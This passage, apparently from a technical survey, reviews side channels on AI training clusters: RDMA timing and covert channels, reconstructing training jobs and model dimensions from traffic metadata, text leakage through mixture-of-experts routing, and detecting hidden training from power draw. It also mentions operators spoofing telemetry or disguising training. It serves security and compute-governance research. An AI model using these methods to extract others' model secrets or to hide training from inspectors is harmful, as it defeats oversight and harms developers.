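Even the fastest of these channels would take almost ten hours to carry 140 GB of weights, but any of them could carry a password or a short description of a model. These rates apply only if malicious code is already running where the secret is.

### RDMA cards and the network beyond the server

Attacks across a network are older than most of this work, but they had different targets. *Pythia*, by Tsai, Payer and Zhang, exploited the small memory on RDMA network cards. A card uses this memory to store the locations, in its server's main memory, of the most recently used blocks of data. A request takes longer if the card must first fetch the location from main memory.

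The attacker and victim were two clients of the same server. The attacker filled the memory of the server's network card with entries for other locations, waited, and then requested the target block. A fast answer meant the victim had used that block in the meantime. One round took as little as 57 microseconds, and the attacker was right 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker worked entirely from its own machine, and the server's processor had no record of the requests because RDMA bypasses it.

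*Pythia* recovers which piece of data someone read, but only if the attacker also has permission to read that data. This condition can hold in a shared database or storage service. In a training cluster, the attack might reveal which part of a shared dataset another team's job was loading. It would reveal little about the gradient exchange, because the GPUs reuse the same buffers and there is no reason to give another tenant read access to them.

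*Bankrupt Covert Channel* (2020) showed how a sender and receiver can use RDMA to communicate covertly through a third machine. Main memory is divided into banks, each of which can serve only a limited number of requests at once. To signal a 1, the sender directs bursts of ordinary read requests at one bank in the third machine, and the receiver detects that the bank has slowed down. To signal a 0, the sender sends nothing. The two don't need to contact each other directly, so blocking traffic between two jobs would not stop them from communicating this way if both are allowed to use the same storage server.

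Current RDMA cards still have the contention between tenants that a side channel needs. In *Noisy Neighbor*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) tested NVIDIA's BlueField-3 with two tenants in separate containers (isolated software environments on one server). One tenant cut the other's bandwidth from 26.61 to 1.64 gigabits per second by opening many connections and flooding them with requests. Other attacks raised latency by up to 1,117 times. A training job that merely sends its gradients would disturb its neighbours less than these deliberate attacks did. Kim and colleagues did not try to infer anything from the contention.

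An observer who shares only the switches has the weakest position, which also seems to be the least studied. Chalmers' *Bifröst* (2026), a research project on secure networks for distributed training, describes network threats to such training as largely unexplored. No published experiment appears to show a tenant reconstructing another tenant's training run from delays at a shared switch.

A tenant that shared a busy link between two parts of a cluster could probably detect a large gradient exchange, because it lasts for a second or more and repeats at regular intervals. The timing would reveal the length of a training step and when the run stopped. Learning more than that looks difficult. If an operator splits traffic into many flows, as Meta did, the flows may take different paths, and the tenant's messages might share links with only some of them. Other jobs on the same links would also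 produce bursts, and the tenant would have no source or destination addresses to tell them apart.

### From fingerprints to a real training run

The attacks were highly accurate in these experiments, but recovering the design of a frontier model would depend on several conditions that the experiments did not test.

All the classifiers chose from a closed set. A classifier trained on 18 applications assigns every trace to one of the 18, even if the trace comes from a different program, unless its designers add a way to reject unfamiliar traces. A developer's unreleased model will be missing from the set. The attacker could record traces of similar models on its own hardware and look for the nearest match, but this would only show which known model the new one resembles, and might miss the features that make the new model valuable.

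False alarms are a bigger problem when targets are rare. Suppose one job in a thousand on a shared cluster is a large training run, and a classifier wrongly flags 2% of the other jobs. It would raise about 20 false alarms for every real run. The published tests used equal numbers of traces from each program, so their scores do not account for how rare the targets are. A real run that lasts for weeks is easier to identify in one respect, because the attacker has time to check again.

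Accuracy also falls when the candidates resemble one another. In his Polytechnic University of Milan thesis, *TEXAS*, Motta tested 30 workloads on consumer graphics cards, with the attacker and the victim sharing a single GPU. His attack timed two parts of the GPU and combined the results. It recognised the category of workload, such as Transformer, image-recognition network or cryptocurrency mining, with F1 scores above 0.90. For individual models, the scores ranged from 0.96 when the designs were distinct to 0.63 when they were similar.

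Competing language models are mostly similar in this sense, and a rival would want to know the details that separate them. Motta also had to retrain the classifier for each type of GPU, so an attacker would need its own copy of the victim's hardware, which could be expensive for an unusual cluster. Sharing a whole GPU lets an attacker measure much more than sharing a link does, so 0.63 may well be optimistic for someone who sees only network delays.

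The models were also tiny. A network with 512 hidden neurons that sorts MNIST's 784-pixel images into ten digits has about 407,000 parameters, and its gradient takes up 1.6 MB at 4 bytes per value. A 70-billion-parameter model has more than 170,000 times as many parameters. The larger size might help the attacker, because the bursts last longer and are harder to miss. But the MNIST models in the NVLink tests used only data parallelism, whereas a large run combines several forms of parallelism, and their messages overlap on the same links. Nobody seems to have tested whether an outsider who measures delays could tell those messages apart.

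Noise from other tenants also hinders an attacker, who can compensate by measuring repeatedly. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) gives figures for a related attack on a cache that language-model services share among customers. Under ordinary load, a single measurement was right 69.5% of the time, and a majority vote over nine measurements was right 89.5% of the time. When about 61% of the activity overlapped with other tenants' requests, these rates fell to 52.5% and 56.2%.

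If the measurements are independent, the same arithmetic gives 17 measurements for a 95% chance of being right under ordinary load and roughly 1,100 in the noisier case. An attacker on a serving system may not get a thousand opportunities, but training repeats the same operations at every step. At ten seconds per step, 1,100 steps take about three hours, and a large run lasts for weeks. Background noise is therefore poor protection for anything that stays constant throughout the run, such as step length or gradient size, though it better protects one-off events such as the use of a particular document.

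The NVLink attacks used P100 and V100 GPUs, and apparently no one has published a replication on servers with NVIDIA's later A100, H100 or Blackwell GPUs. In the DGX-1, each NVLink connection joins one GPU directly to another, and some pairs have no direct connection. Later training servers connect every GPU to switch chips called NVSwitch, which let any GPU reach any other.

NVSwitch probably makes timing attacks harder for tenants on separate GPUs. It has enough capacity for all the GPUs in a server to communicate at once, so traffic between two of them should barely delay traffic between two others. An attacker would have to send data to or from one of the victim's own GPUs, which a cloud that isolates its tenants properly would block. However, the counters could reveal more, because a GPU's links to the switch carry everything it sends to every other GPU.

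Since the A100, NVIDIA has also made it possible to partition a single GPU among customers and give each a separate part of the L2 cache. Dutta and colleagues considered this as a defence but found that it could not be enabled for programs that span several GPUs, which include nearly all large training runs. Contention within a single unpartitioned GPU still occurs, as Motta demonstrated his attack on cards including the RTX 5070, a consumer model of the Blackwell generation.

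## What traffic sizes, times and destinations reveal

An observer who can read a switch's flow records sees traffic directly instead of inferring it from delays. Each record lists a transfer's source, destination, start and end times and number of bytes, but not its contents. A tap on an encrypted link usually yields much the same information. At least two cloud operators have used such metadata to work out how their customers' training jobs are organised. An observer can also use the same records to calculate estimates of a model's dimensions. If the model is a mixture of experts, the records also depend on the training text.

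### From flow records to a training timeline

Traffic metadata reveals which form of parallelism a training job uses because each form produces its own pattern. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), a study of how jobs on a shared network slow one another down, notes that each form has its own collective operations, message sizes, GPU groups and synchronization points.

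Jiang and colleagues' monitoring system, LLMPrism, uses these patterns to recognise which GPUs form a job, then identify the job's parallelism, and then reconstruct its timeline. A hypothetical job with eight-way tensor parallelism on eight-GPU servers shows how flow records can support each stage.

GPUs that exchange data probably belong to the same job, since customers have little reason to send tensors to one another. The observer can therefore group GPUs by job by recording flows for a minute or so and linking every pair that communicated. The recording has to cover at least one full training step, because two data-parallel copies of a model may exchange nothing until they combine their gradients.

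In this example, the links form eight separate groups instead of one. The first GPU in each server sends network traffic only to the first GPUs in other servers, the second only to other second GPUs, and so on. Traffic among the eight GPUs in a server would connect the groups, but it stays on NVLink and doesn't pass through the network switches. An operator who knows which address belongs to which server can still see that all eight groups span the same servers and merge them into one job. This method would wrongly merge two small jobs that shared exactly the same servers, although their bursts would probably come at different times, which could help the operator separate them.

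The observer can then use message sizes and times to tell the forms of parallelism apart. A pipeline pair exchanges messages of one size many times per step, because every micro-batch produces activations of the same shape. A data-parallel pair exchanges little for most of the step and then a large burst, often in pieces of several sizes, because the software groups the gradients of different layers into blocks. The observer can also check whether the labels given to different pairs are consistent. If GPU A shares a data-parallel group with B, and B with C, then A and C must be in the same group, even if they never communicate directly because they are not neighbours on the ring.

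The end of each gradient burst marks the end of a step. The pipeline messages between two bursts show when each micro-batch passed from one group of layers to the next, and a late message shows which GPU is slow. Jiang and colleagues report that their tool, LLMPrism, reconstructs these timelines with an error within 0.3%, or less than a tenth of a second in a 30-second step. They have run it on a large production platform since October 2024.

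Alibaba Cloud developed another such system, *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), because it could not see how its customers' models were built. SkeletonHunter infers which network paths a training job uses from the periodic traffic bursts at each end. It gathers data from more than 40,000 network endpoints in about 2,000 concurrent jobs and analyses it on only two mid-range servers. It found network failures with 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall. These figures measure how well it finds faults rather than how well it reconstructs jobs, but large errors in the inferred paths would presumably have caused it to miss failures.

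The operator can also judge fairly well from a job's duration and hardware type whether it is a test. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the containers on their platform ran for less than an hour, while those with better hardware tended to run longer. They attribute this to customers debugging on cheaper configurations before starting the real training.

Both systems used the operator's full view of the network. Someone tapping a single cable would see only some of the communicating pairs and might not know which addresses share a server. They could still recognise the periodic traffic pattern of a training run, but could probably not reconstruct the whole job.

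### Estimating a model's size from its gradients

An observer can use the ring formula to estimate the gradient's size from the traffic, and from that the number of parameters. Suppose a job uses 256 GPUs in data-parallel rings of eight, and each GPU sends 7.66 GB during the gradient exchange. Each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 times the size of its tensor, so the tensor is about 4.4 GB. Rings of eight mean there are eight copies of the model, so each copy occupies 32 GPUs and the full gradient is 32 × 4.4 GB, or about 140 GB.

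That corresponds to 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes per value, but only 35 billion at the 4 bytes Meta used for Llama 3's gradients. Sharded data parallelism sends more traffic than the plain form, so an observer who confused the two would overestimate the size of a sharded model by half. The timing should prevent this mistake, because sharded weights must arrive before the forward pass, when a plain data-parallel job is not exchanging gradients.

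### Working back from a 134 MB message

Pipeline messages carry information about a model's shape as well as its size. A message holds one value for every token and every position in the hidden vector, so its length in bytes is

batch × sequence length × hidden size × bytes per value

where the batch is the number of text sequences in a micro-batch. The messages in the example of a 70-billion-parameter model were 134,217,728 bytes. At 2 bytes per value, the product of the other three numbers is 67,108,864, or 2 to the power 26.

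This product rules out many values for the three numbers but does not determine them. All three must be powers of two, because only powers of two divide a power of two. A hidden size of 5,120 or 12,288 is therefore impossible, assuming the message has no padding and the observer has added up all its fragments correctly. If the sending GPUs split one tensor among eight network cards and the observer sees traffic from only one card, every estimate will be too small by a factor of eight.

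Many combinations still fit, including some with each of the hidden sizes Meta chose for the three original Llama 3 models (4,096, 8,192 and 16,384). The gradient estimate helps to choose among them. A dense language model has very roughly 12 × layers × hidden size² parameters, so for a given parameter count, each candidate hidden size implies a number of layers. The table shows the number of layers for 70 billion parameters, and the time that a GPU holding one thirty-second of the model would need for the forward computation behind each message. The times assume 400 trillion operations per second, about the speed Meta reported for Llama 3.

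| Hidden size | Tokens per message | Batch × sequence length | Implied layers | Forward computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 32,768 | 8 × 4,096 or 4 × 8,192 | About 1,390 | 358 ms |
| 4,096 | 16,384 | 4 × 4,096 or 2 × 8,192 | About 350 | 179 ms |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 2 × 4,096 or 1 × 8,192 | About 87 | 90 ms |
| 16,384 | 4,096 | 1 × 4,096 | About 22 | 45 ms |

A hidden size of 8,192 looks most likely, because developers don't normally build models of this size with 350 layers or only 22. Timing provides a separate check, because a wider model fits fewer tokens into the same message and so needs less computing time between messages. The observer would have to know the type of GPU and allow for the backward pass, which takes about twice as long as the forward pass. But computing times in neighbouring rows differ by a factor of two, so a rough estimate of the GPU's speed may be enough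 to tell them apart.

Two sequences of 4,096 tokens are much harder to tell from one of 8,192. Attention, the part of a layer that relates tokens to one another, takes longer per token in long sequences, but at these lengths it accounts for a small part of the computation. A change in sequence length during the run would help an observer. Meta doubled Llama 3's sequence length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens early in training. If a developer did this without changing the number of sequences in a micro-batch, the pipeline messages would double in size.

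An observer who knows how many tokens each message holds can count messages to work out the number of tokens per step. If each message holds 8,192 tokens and each of eight copies of the model sends 32 messages per step, the job processes about 2.1 million tokens per step. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per step. Multiplying by the number of steps gives the total computation, which is probably the figure an inspector needs most when checking a limit on training.

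These are calculations from published formulas, and they assume a clean record of the training traffic of a conventional dense model. Nobody seems to have published a blind test in which an observer recovers a frontier-scale model's dimensions from its encrypted traffic.

### Why expert models leak more

Two runs of a dense model with the same configuration but different training text should produce the same message sizes. With a mixture-of-experts model, the traffic would differ because the router's choices depend on the text. *MoX* (2026), which proposes a way to route this traffic over optical networks, describes it as uneven, because some experts receive more tokens than others, and as changing with every batch.

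Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *MixNet* while training Mixtral 8×7B, a model with eight experts per layer, on 128 GPUs in a production data center. The load on each expert varied considerably from one step to the next. This variation shrank as training went on, because developers usually add a penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly. Even after the loads had evened out, most of the traffic still ran between a few pairs of GPUs.

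Expert traffic made up 30% of all bytes in one Mixtral configuration, second to tensor-parallel traffic, and more than 80% in two other models that did not use tensor parallelism. Only GPUs that hold experts from the same layers exchange expert traffic, so an observer who maps which GPUs exchange it can see where one pipeline stage ends and the next begins.

An observer at a network switch can see much of this traffic when the experts span several servers. *Scheduling Parallel Optical Circuit Switches for AI Training* (2026) recorded the token counts between every pair of 64 GPUs in eight servers for each expert layer of a 57-billion-parameter model. Seven-eighths of those counts describe traffic between servers, so a network observer could in principle estimate them. The estimate would be coarser if the GPUs bundled their tokens before sending them to another server, as NVIDIA's library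 does in its training mode. If all the experts sat within one 72-GPU NVLink domain, none of this traffic would pass through the network switches.

The sizes of expert messages could also reveal the hidden size. Each message contains a whole number of token vectors, so message sizes differ by multiples of one vector's size. Li and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where a token takes 5,120 bytes at 1 byte per value, which implies a hidden size of 5,120. An observer who found the vector's size this way would not need to guess the batch or sequence length. Padding and routing information sent with the tokens would make the vector's size harder to find.

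### Reconstructing text from each token's experts

How much the routing reveals about the text depends on whether the observer knows which experts each token used or only how many tokens each expert received.

In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) assumed an attacker who knows which experts the router selected in each layer for every token, but not the activations or the router's scores. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with 24 layers and 32 experts per layer, of which the router selects four for each token.

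A second model was trained to predict the text from the selections the first model made while processing 100 million tokens of web text. On new 32-token passages, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that considered one token at a time recovered 63.1%, so a good part of the accuracy came from context. Randomly changing some of the recorded selections to imitate measurement errors lowered the accuracy but did not eliminate the leak.

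The expert selections contain more than enough information to identify a token. The router can choose four experts out of 32 in 35,960 ways, which gives about 15 bits per layer and 363 bits over 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the real figure at no more than 206 bits, because the router chooses some combinations more often than others. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits.

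An observer on a network would learn which GPUs a token went to rather than which experts it used. If eight GPUs held four experts each, a token's four choices could fall on 162 different sets of GPUs, which is about 7 bits per layer. Over 24 layers, this could in principle still be enough to identify many tokens. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest that an attacker might only need to detect which GPU is active at a given moment. They did not test this, and all their main results assume the attacker sees every layer.

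Their attacker already had the selections. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed how an attacker inside the machine could obtain them. This attacker shared a processor core or a GPU with the victim, as well as the software library containing the model. As the model wrote an answer one token at a time, the attacker inferred the active experts from memory access times, which someone watching a network switch could not have measured. This recovered 92.8% of the answer's tokens on a CPU and 82.5% on a GPU, compared with 93.6% when the researchers read the selections directly from the software.

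The decoder's accuracy also depended on the kind of text it was trained on. With exact selections, it recovered 93.6% of tokens in general answers when trained on similar answers, but only 67.8% when trained on medical ones.

### What totals per expert reveal

Models process a whole prompt at once before they start to answer. Each expert handles all its tokens together during this phase, so Ding and colleagues could recover only how many tokens each expert received. From these totals, their attack identified a patient's illness from a list of 116 in 99.8% of cases when the health records followed a fixed template of about 50 tokens. When the prompts were free-form, even exact totals identified the illness in only 56.5% of cases for the same model, compared with 0.86% for guessing. For a small model with four experts per layer, the figure was 9.5%.

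These prompts were so short that the totals were close to a record of individual choices. The model had 64 experts per layer and selected six per token, so for 50 tokens, each expert received fewer than five tokens on average.

A training micro-batch is far larger. In the configuration that Liao and colleagues measured, it held eight sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 32,768 tokens in all. With each token sent to six of 64 experts, an expert would receive about 3,070 tokens on average. A 50-token record would account for fewer than five of those, and ordinary variation in the rest of the text would hide them.

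These totals alone contain too little information to reconstruct a whole batch of ordinary text. If gpt-oss-20b processed a micro-batch of 32,768 tokens, it would produce 768 totals, one for each of the 32 experts in each of 24 layers. Each total is between 0 and 32,768, which takes about 15 bits, so together they contain at most about 11,520 bits, or 0.35 bits per token. Good language models need roughly two to three bits per token to encode ordinary text.

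Totals can still reveal a property that the whole batch shares. Yang and Liu (2026) tested this in *CipherGenome* with a model trained on DNA. In their system, the client encrypts its data before sending it to rented servers that hold the experts, but a coordinator has to know how many tokens go to each expert, rounded up to a multiple of 256. From the 192 rounded counts for a stretch of 1,024 tokens, a simple classifier identified which of 16 organisms the DNA came from with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

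Accuracy rose to 78.8% with 4,096 tokens. A longer sequence helps here because all its tokens come from the same organism, so the organism's effect on the counts builds up while random variation averages out. Rounding also matters less as the counts grow. With only 256 tokens, no expert could receive more than one block, and the classifier did no better than chance. Yang and Liu simulated the coordinator's view rather than capturing network traffic.

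### The cost of padding

Padding adds dummy data to messages to hide their true size. Yang and Liu padded every expert in a layer to the count of that layer's busiest expert, so the coordinator saw only one count per layer.

| Padding | Accuracy, 1,024 tokens | Data slots | Accuracy, 4,096 tokens | Data slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 256 only | 54.9% | 1.00 | 78.8% | 1.00 |
| To the layer's busiest expert, in blocks of 256 | 8.9% | 1.38 | 23.3% | 1.22 |
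| To the layer's busiest expert, in steps of 16 | 25.0% | 0.95 | 43.8% | 1.12 |
| Counts independent of the input | 6.25% (chance) | 2.71 | – | – |

For the shorter sequences, padding in blocks of 256 reduced the classifier almost to guessing but used 1.38 times as many data slots. For the longer ones, the classifier's accuracy was 23.3%, still clearly better than chance, because the busiest expert's count also depends on the input. Padding in smaller blocks sent less data but revealed that count more precisely.

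Only the option with the highest overhead hides the counts completely, and that overhead would probably be higher in a larger model. The option gives every expert as many slots as there are tokens, so a model that selects two of eight experts sends four times the data it needs. In Yang and Liu's test the factor was only 2.71 because rounding to blocks had already inflated the baseline. For a model that selects six of 64 experts, the factor would be almost eleven.

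Even the lighter padding could slow training noticeably. *Cross-Layer Analysis of Thermal Tuning Stalls in Wafer-Scale Optical Interconnects* (2026) found that expert exchanges took 44% of each training step on average in a Mixtral-style model on eight H100 GPUs. If padding made them take 1.38 times as long, each step would take about 17% longer. The slowdown might be smaller in a well-balanced training run, where the busiest expert receives little more than the average.

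### What carries over from inference to training

The attacks on text and DNA all targeted inference, in which a finished model processes a user's input. Individual documents are much harder to recover from ordinary pre-training traffic, because each micro-batch mixes text from many sources and a network observer sees only totals. The attacker also lacks the labelled examples that the decoders need. In the experiments, attackers could get these by running the same model, or one from the same family, on known text. They could not do this with a developer's unreleased model, whose router also keeps changing during training.

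A machine that hosts some of the experts can see more than totals. It doesn't need to rely on routing because it also receives the tokens' activations, from which Yang and Liu recovered up to 99.8% of the DNA tokens.

Pre-training traffic could plausibly leak the general mix of data. If a developer switched from web pages to code, the load on the experts would probably shift, and the shift would persist over thousands of steps. An observer might notice the change without being able to identify the new data. This is a guess based on the DNA results, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

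Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on narrower data, is probably more exposed than training from scratch. If the original model is open-weight, an attacker can download it and record how its experts respond to different kinds of text. Fine-tuning may change the weights little, so these records could still apply, and a batch of similar documents probably produces a clearer pattern than a mixed one. An observer might therefore be able to tell medical records from legal contracts, but not read either.

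Reinforcement learning also includes inference, when the model generates text. In an example from Li and colleagues, a GPU processes 256 tokens at a time during generation, compared with tens of thousands in a training micro-batch. For a model with gpt-oss-20b's experts, the totals from such a small batch could contain up to 24 bits per token, so the counting argument no longer rules out reconstruction. But the 256 tokens would come from dozens of unrelated answers, and nobody seems to have shown that an observer could separate them. Developers may also keep generation within one NVLink domain for speed, which would hide the expert traffic from the network switches.

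## What power draw and electromagnetic emissions reveal

Keeping traffic within an NVLink domain hides it from the network switches, but the GPUs still draw power and give off electromagnetic emissions. A chip uses more energy when more of its transistors switch, so the current in its power cable and the magnetic field that current creates both vary with the chip's workload. The chip's clocks and voltage regulators also emit radio waves whose strength varies with the workload.

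Researchers have used power draw and electromagnetic emissions to tell whether a GPU is training a model, and to recover the structure of models running inference. Most of their experiments measured a single GPU or a single server, and the main evidence about whole buildings comes from a simulation.

### Why power changes during a training step

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded each GPU's power draw every 100 milliseconds during 1,788 fine-tuning runs, mostly on groups of four GPUs. Fine-tuning goes through the same phases as training from scratch, so the recordings show how power changes within a training step.

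The forward pass draws high power for a short time, because matrix multiplications keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy. The backward pass lasts longer, and its power draw varies more. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two, one to compute the gradient of the weights and one to compute the gradient that goes back to the previous layer. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token (a multiplication and an addition), so the backward pass takes about four. An observer can use the total of about six operations per parameter per token to estimate the computation in a training step.

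GPUs do less arithmetic while they exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model, based on published measurements, in which power drops by about 30% during this phase. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports another dip, observed during the optimizer update. The update does little arithmetic on each weight but reads and writes several numbers for it, so GPU memory speed is probably the limit. When a run saves a checkpoint, computation mostly stops, and power falls to a low plateau until the save finishes.

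Inference has no backward pass or optimizer update. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that a GPU draws 80–90% of its rated power while it processes a prompt and 40–60% while it writes the answer, because memory speed limits how fast it can write. Power rises when requests arrive and falls as they finish, so its pattern depends on what users send.

The level of power draw reveals little about the size of a large model. Wang and colleagues found that power increases with model size, batch size and text length, but only until the GPU nears its power limit. After that, extra work makes each step longer instead. An observer therefore learns more from the timing of changes in power than from their size.

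### How thousands of GPUs add up

A meter on a building's power feed records the total power drawn by all the GPUs inside. If N GPUs reduce their power at the same moment, the total drops N times as much as it would for one GPU. If their power varies independently, the changes partly cancel, and the variation in the total grows only with the square root of N.

In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, a GPU's workload draws up to 850 watts, so a 30% drop is 255 watts. When 16,384 GPUs drop together, the total falls by 4.2 megawatts. If each GPU's power instead varied independently by about 255 watts, the total would typically vary by 128 × 255 watts, or 33 kilowatts, which is 1/128 of the synchronised drop.

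Training keeps GPUs synchronised because none can start the next step until all have contributed their gradients. Inference servers do not need this synchronisation with one another.

Noise from individual cards matters less in a large cluster. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the card's own power management caused a slow oscillation, which resembled a training cycle closely enough to cause a false alarm. Separate cards should oscillate out of step, so across N cards the combined oscillation would grow with the square root of N, while the training signal grows with N. The A100's power also varied by only about 0.4% from step to step when it trained alone, because a single GPU has no others to wait for. Training can therefore be easier to detect in a building's power draw than in one card's, at least with a meter too slow to distinguish the phases within a step.

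In real runs, the drop is probably shallower than in this calculation, because GPUs in different pipeline stages start and finish at different times and software often sends some gradients while the backward pass is still running. These power swings can disturb the grid, so operators have begun to smooth them, which would also weaken the signal.

### Recognising training from a single GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and sampled the current ten million times per second. They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 510 captured training and 170 captured inference, using 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 captured either an idle GPU or non-AI work such as sorting numbers.

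Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, and its F1 score averaged 0.955 over the three classes. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The researchers tested it on models missing from its training data, so it must have learned something common to training runs of different models.

The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training because it produces a brief dip, with its own mix of frequencies, that has no equivalent in inference. Almost all the useful variation was below 20 kHz, much slower than the probe could measure. Accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, so a much cheaper instrument might be good enough.

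The result does not transfer directly to a large training run. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, but if a step takes ten seconds, many five-second recordings will contain none, so an inspector would have to record for longer. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not the generation of answers. This made classification harder in one respect, because training and prompt processing both involve many large matrix multiplications. But a GPU that serves real users switches between prompt processing and generation, and the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would label it. All the recordings also came from the same card.

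In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training from far slower measurements. They sampled nine readings once per second, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic, all of which NVIDIA's management software already provides. Their 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models, and some were on servers with eight GPUs. A classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

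The extra readings presumably make up for some of the lost speed, because a classifier given memory use and PCIe traffic as well as power can recognise training in several ways. The probe on the H200 measured only current. The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because one classifier had three classes and the other had two, and the teams used different workloads.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether the method works on new hardware. A classifier trained on eight GPU models was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, but one trained on a single consumer card was often less than 50% accurate on data-center GPUs. An inspector would therefore need recordings from a range of hardware, though perhaps not from the exact model at the site.

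The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training samples, so if a cloud provider applied it to 10,000 GPUs that were all serving users, roughly 300 would look like training at any given moment. The provider could reduce these false positives by raising the threshold, but might then miss some training.

The choice between a probe and telemetry depends largely on who controls the machine. Telemetry takes almost no effort to collect, but an operator who controls the machine could use software to report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that their method needs hardware that protects the readings from tampering if the operator is being inspected. This is less of a problem for a cloud provider monitoring its customers, because the customers do not control the host. An inspector who owns an external probe does not have to trust the operator's readings, but someone has to install the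 probe inside the server and make sure that nobody interferes with it.

### Detecting training at the building's meter

Kimpson and colleagues asked whether an inspector could use a power meter for the whole site instead of going near the GPUs. They had no measurements from a real multi-GPU facility, so all the power traces in their detection tests are simulated. They took the training part of the simulation from earlier work on grid stability, whose parameters come from published measurements. They wrote the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measured traces.

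In the simulation, one large job accounts for 90% of the site's peak computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs run in the background. The detector is meant to distinguish whether the large job is training or inference by checking for the training cycle, which repeats about once per second as the GPUs compute at high power and then exchange gradients at lower power.

One overheated GPU or congested link slows down the whole training run, so the time per step varies and the signal's frequency drifts. The detector therefore can't rely on finding a strong signal at one fixed frequency. In the simulation, a simple test for a fixed frequency found 98% of training runs when the frequency did not drift, but only 23% at a moderate level of drift.

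The researchers' detector cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that moves only a little from one piece to the next. Training produces this pattern, whereas simulated inference spreads its power over many frequencies. The detector found at least 96% of the training runs, even when the frequency drifted most, and raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings in which the large job was inference.

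There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a site running only inference and small training jobs. Kimpson and colleagues also tried a rule that combines evidence from successive recordings, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. This figure assumes that false alarms occur independently, but at a real site one faulty cooling controller might cause them for weeks.

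To detect the training cycle, a meter must take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A one-second average covers about one full cycle, so the high and low phases cancel out. In the simulation, this reduced the detection rate to 32%. Billing meters typically average over many minutes and would miss the cycle. They would still show roughly when a large run started and stopped, and perhaps whether the load followed users' waking hours, as inference presumably does, or stayed high all night.

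Some kinds of inference also produce a regular cycle, for example when a group of servers processes large batches of prompts one after another, so a regular cycle is not proof of training. An inspector could collect recordings of a site's known cycles for comparison, but would need some cooperation from the operator.

All three research teams also tested ways an operator could disguise training, and found that some made it considerably harder to detect but usually slowed it or made it less efficient.

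The largest runs may also have longer steps than those in the simulation. The detector searches for cycles that last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 16 million tokens per step, which requires 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. On 16,384 GPUs that each perform 400 trillion operations per second, a step would take about six seconds. Kimpson and colleagues say that a detector could also search for slower cycles by using longer pieces of the recording, but they did not test how well this works.

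### What the length of a step reveals

An observer who can measure the length of a step can also estimate how much computation it contains. Suppose that a site's power peaks at 18 megawatts and dips every ten seconds. The simulation allowed 850 watts for each GPU's workload and 250 watts for overhead, which would put the number of GPUs at about 16,400. If the observer settles on 16,384 GPUs that each perform an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one step contains

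16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 10 ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

At six operations per parameter per token, the parameter count times the number of tokens per step is about 1.1 × 10¹⁹. The step length determines only this product, so the estimated model size depends on the assumed number of tokens per step. It is about 680 billion parameters at 16 million tokens and about 2.7 trillion at 4 million.

These figures count only active parameters, the ones the model uses for any one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the total could be several times higher. The estimates also depend on the assumed GPU speed. If the GPUs actually ran at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, both estimates would be a quarter lower.

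A change in step length could also indicate a change in batch size. Meta raised the number of tokens per step in stages, from 4 million to 16 million, while training its largest Llama 3 model. If a run's steps became twice as long while the number of GPUs stayed the same, an observer could guess that the batch had doubled, since the number of parameters normally stays fixed during a run. The observer would still not know the batch size before or after the change. They could get it by counting pipeline messages in the network traffic, then combine it with the power measurement to calculate the number of active parameters.

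An inspector who only wants to check a limit on total computation can use the number of GPUs, their speed and the length of the run, without either number. At 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, the run in this example would take about 177 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Rahman and Tajdari note that a US executive order used 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for reporting training runs until January 2025. For this inspector, the step cycle is useful mainly as evidence that the GPUs are training.

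### Recovering a model's structure

Three research teams have used power draw or electromagnetic emissions to recover details such as the number or size of a model's layers, which the length of a step does not reveal. All three studied models running inference on a single GPU.

In 2022, Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*). Different operations, such as convolution (the main operation in many image-recognition networks), produced different magnetic patterns. The GPU finishes each operation before it starts the next, and the signal drops sharply during the short pause between them, so an observer can see where one operation ends and another begins.

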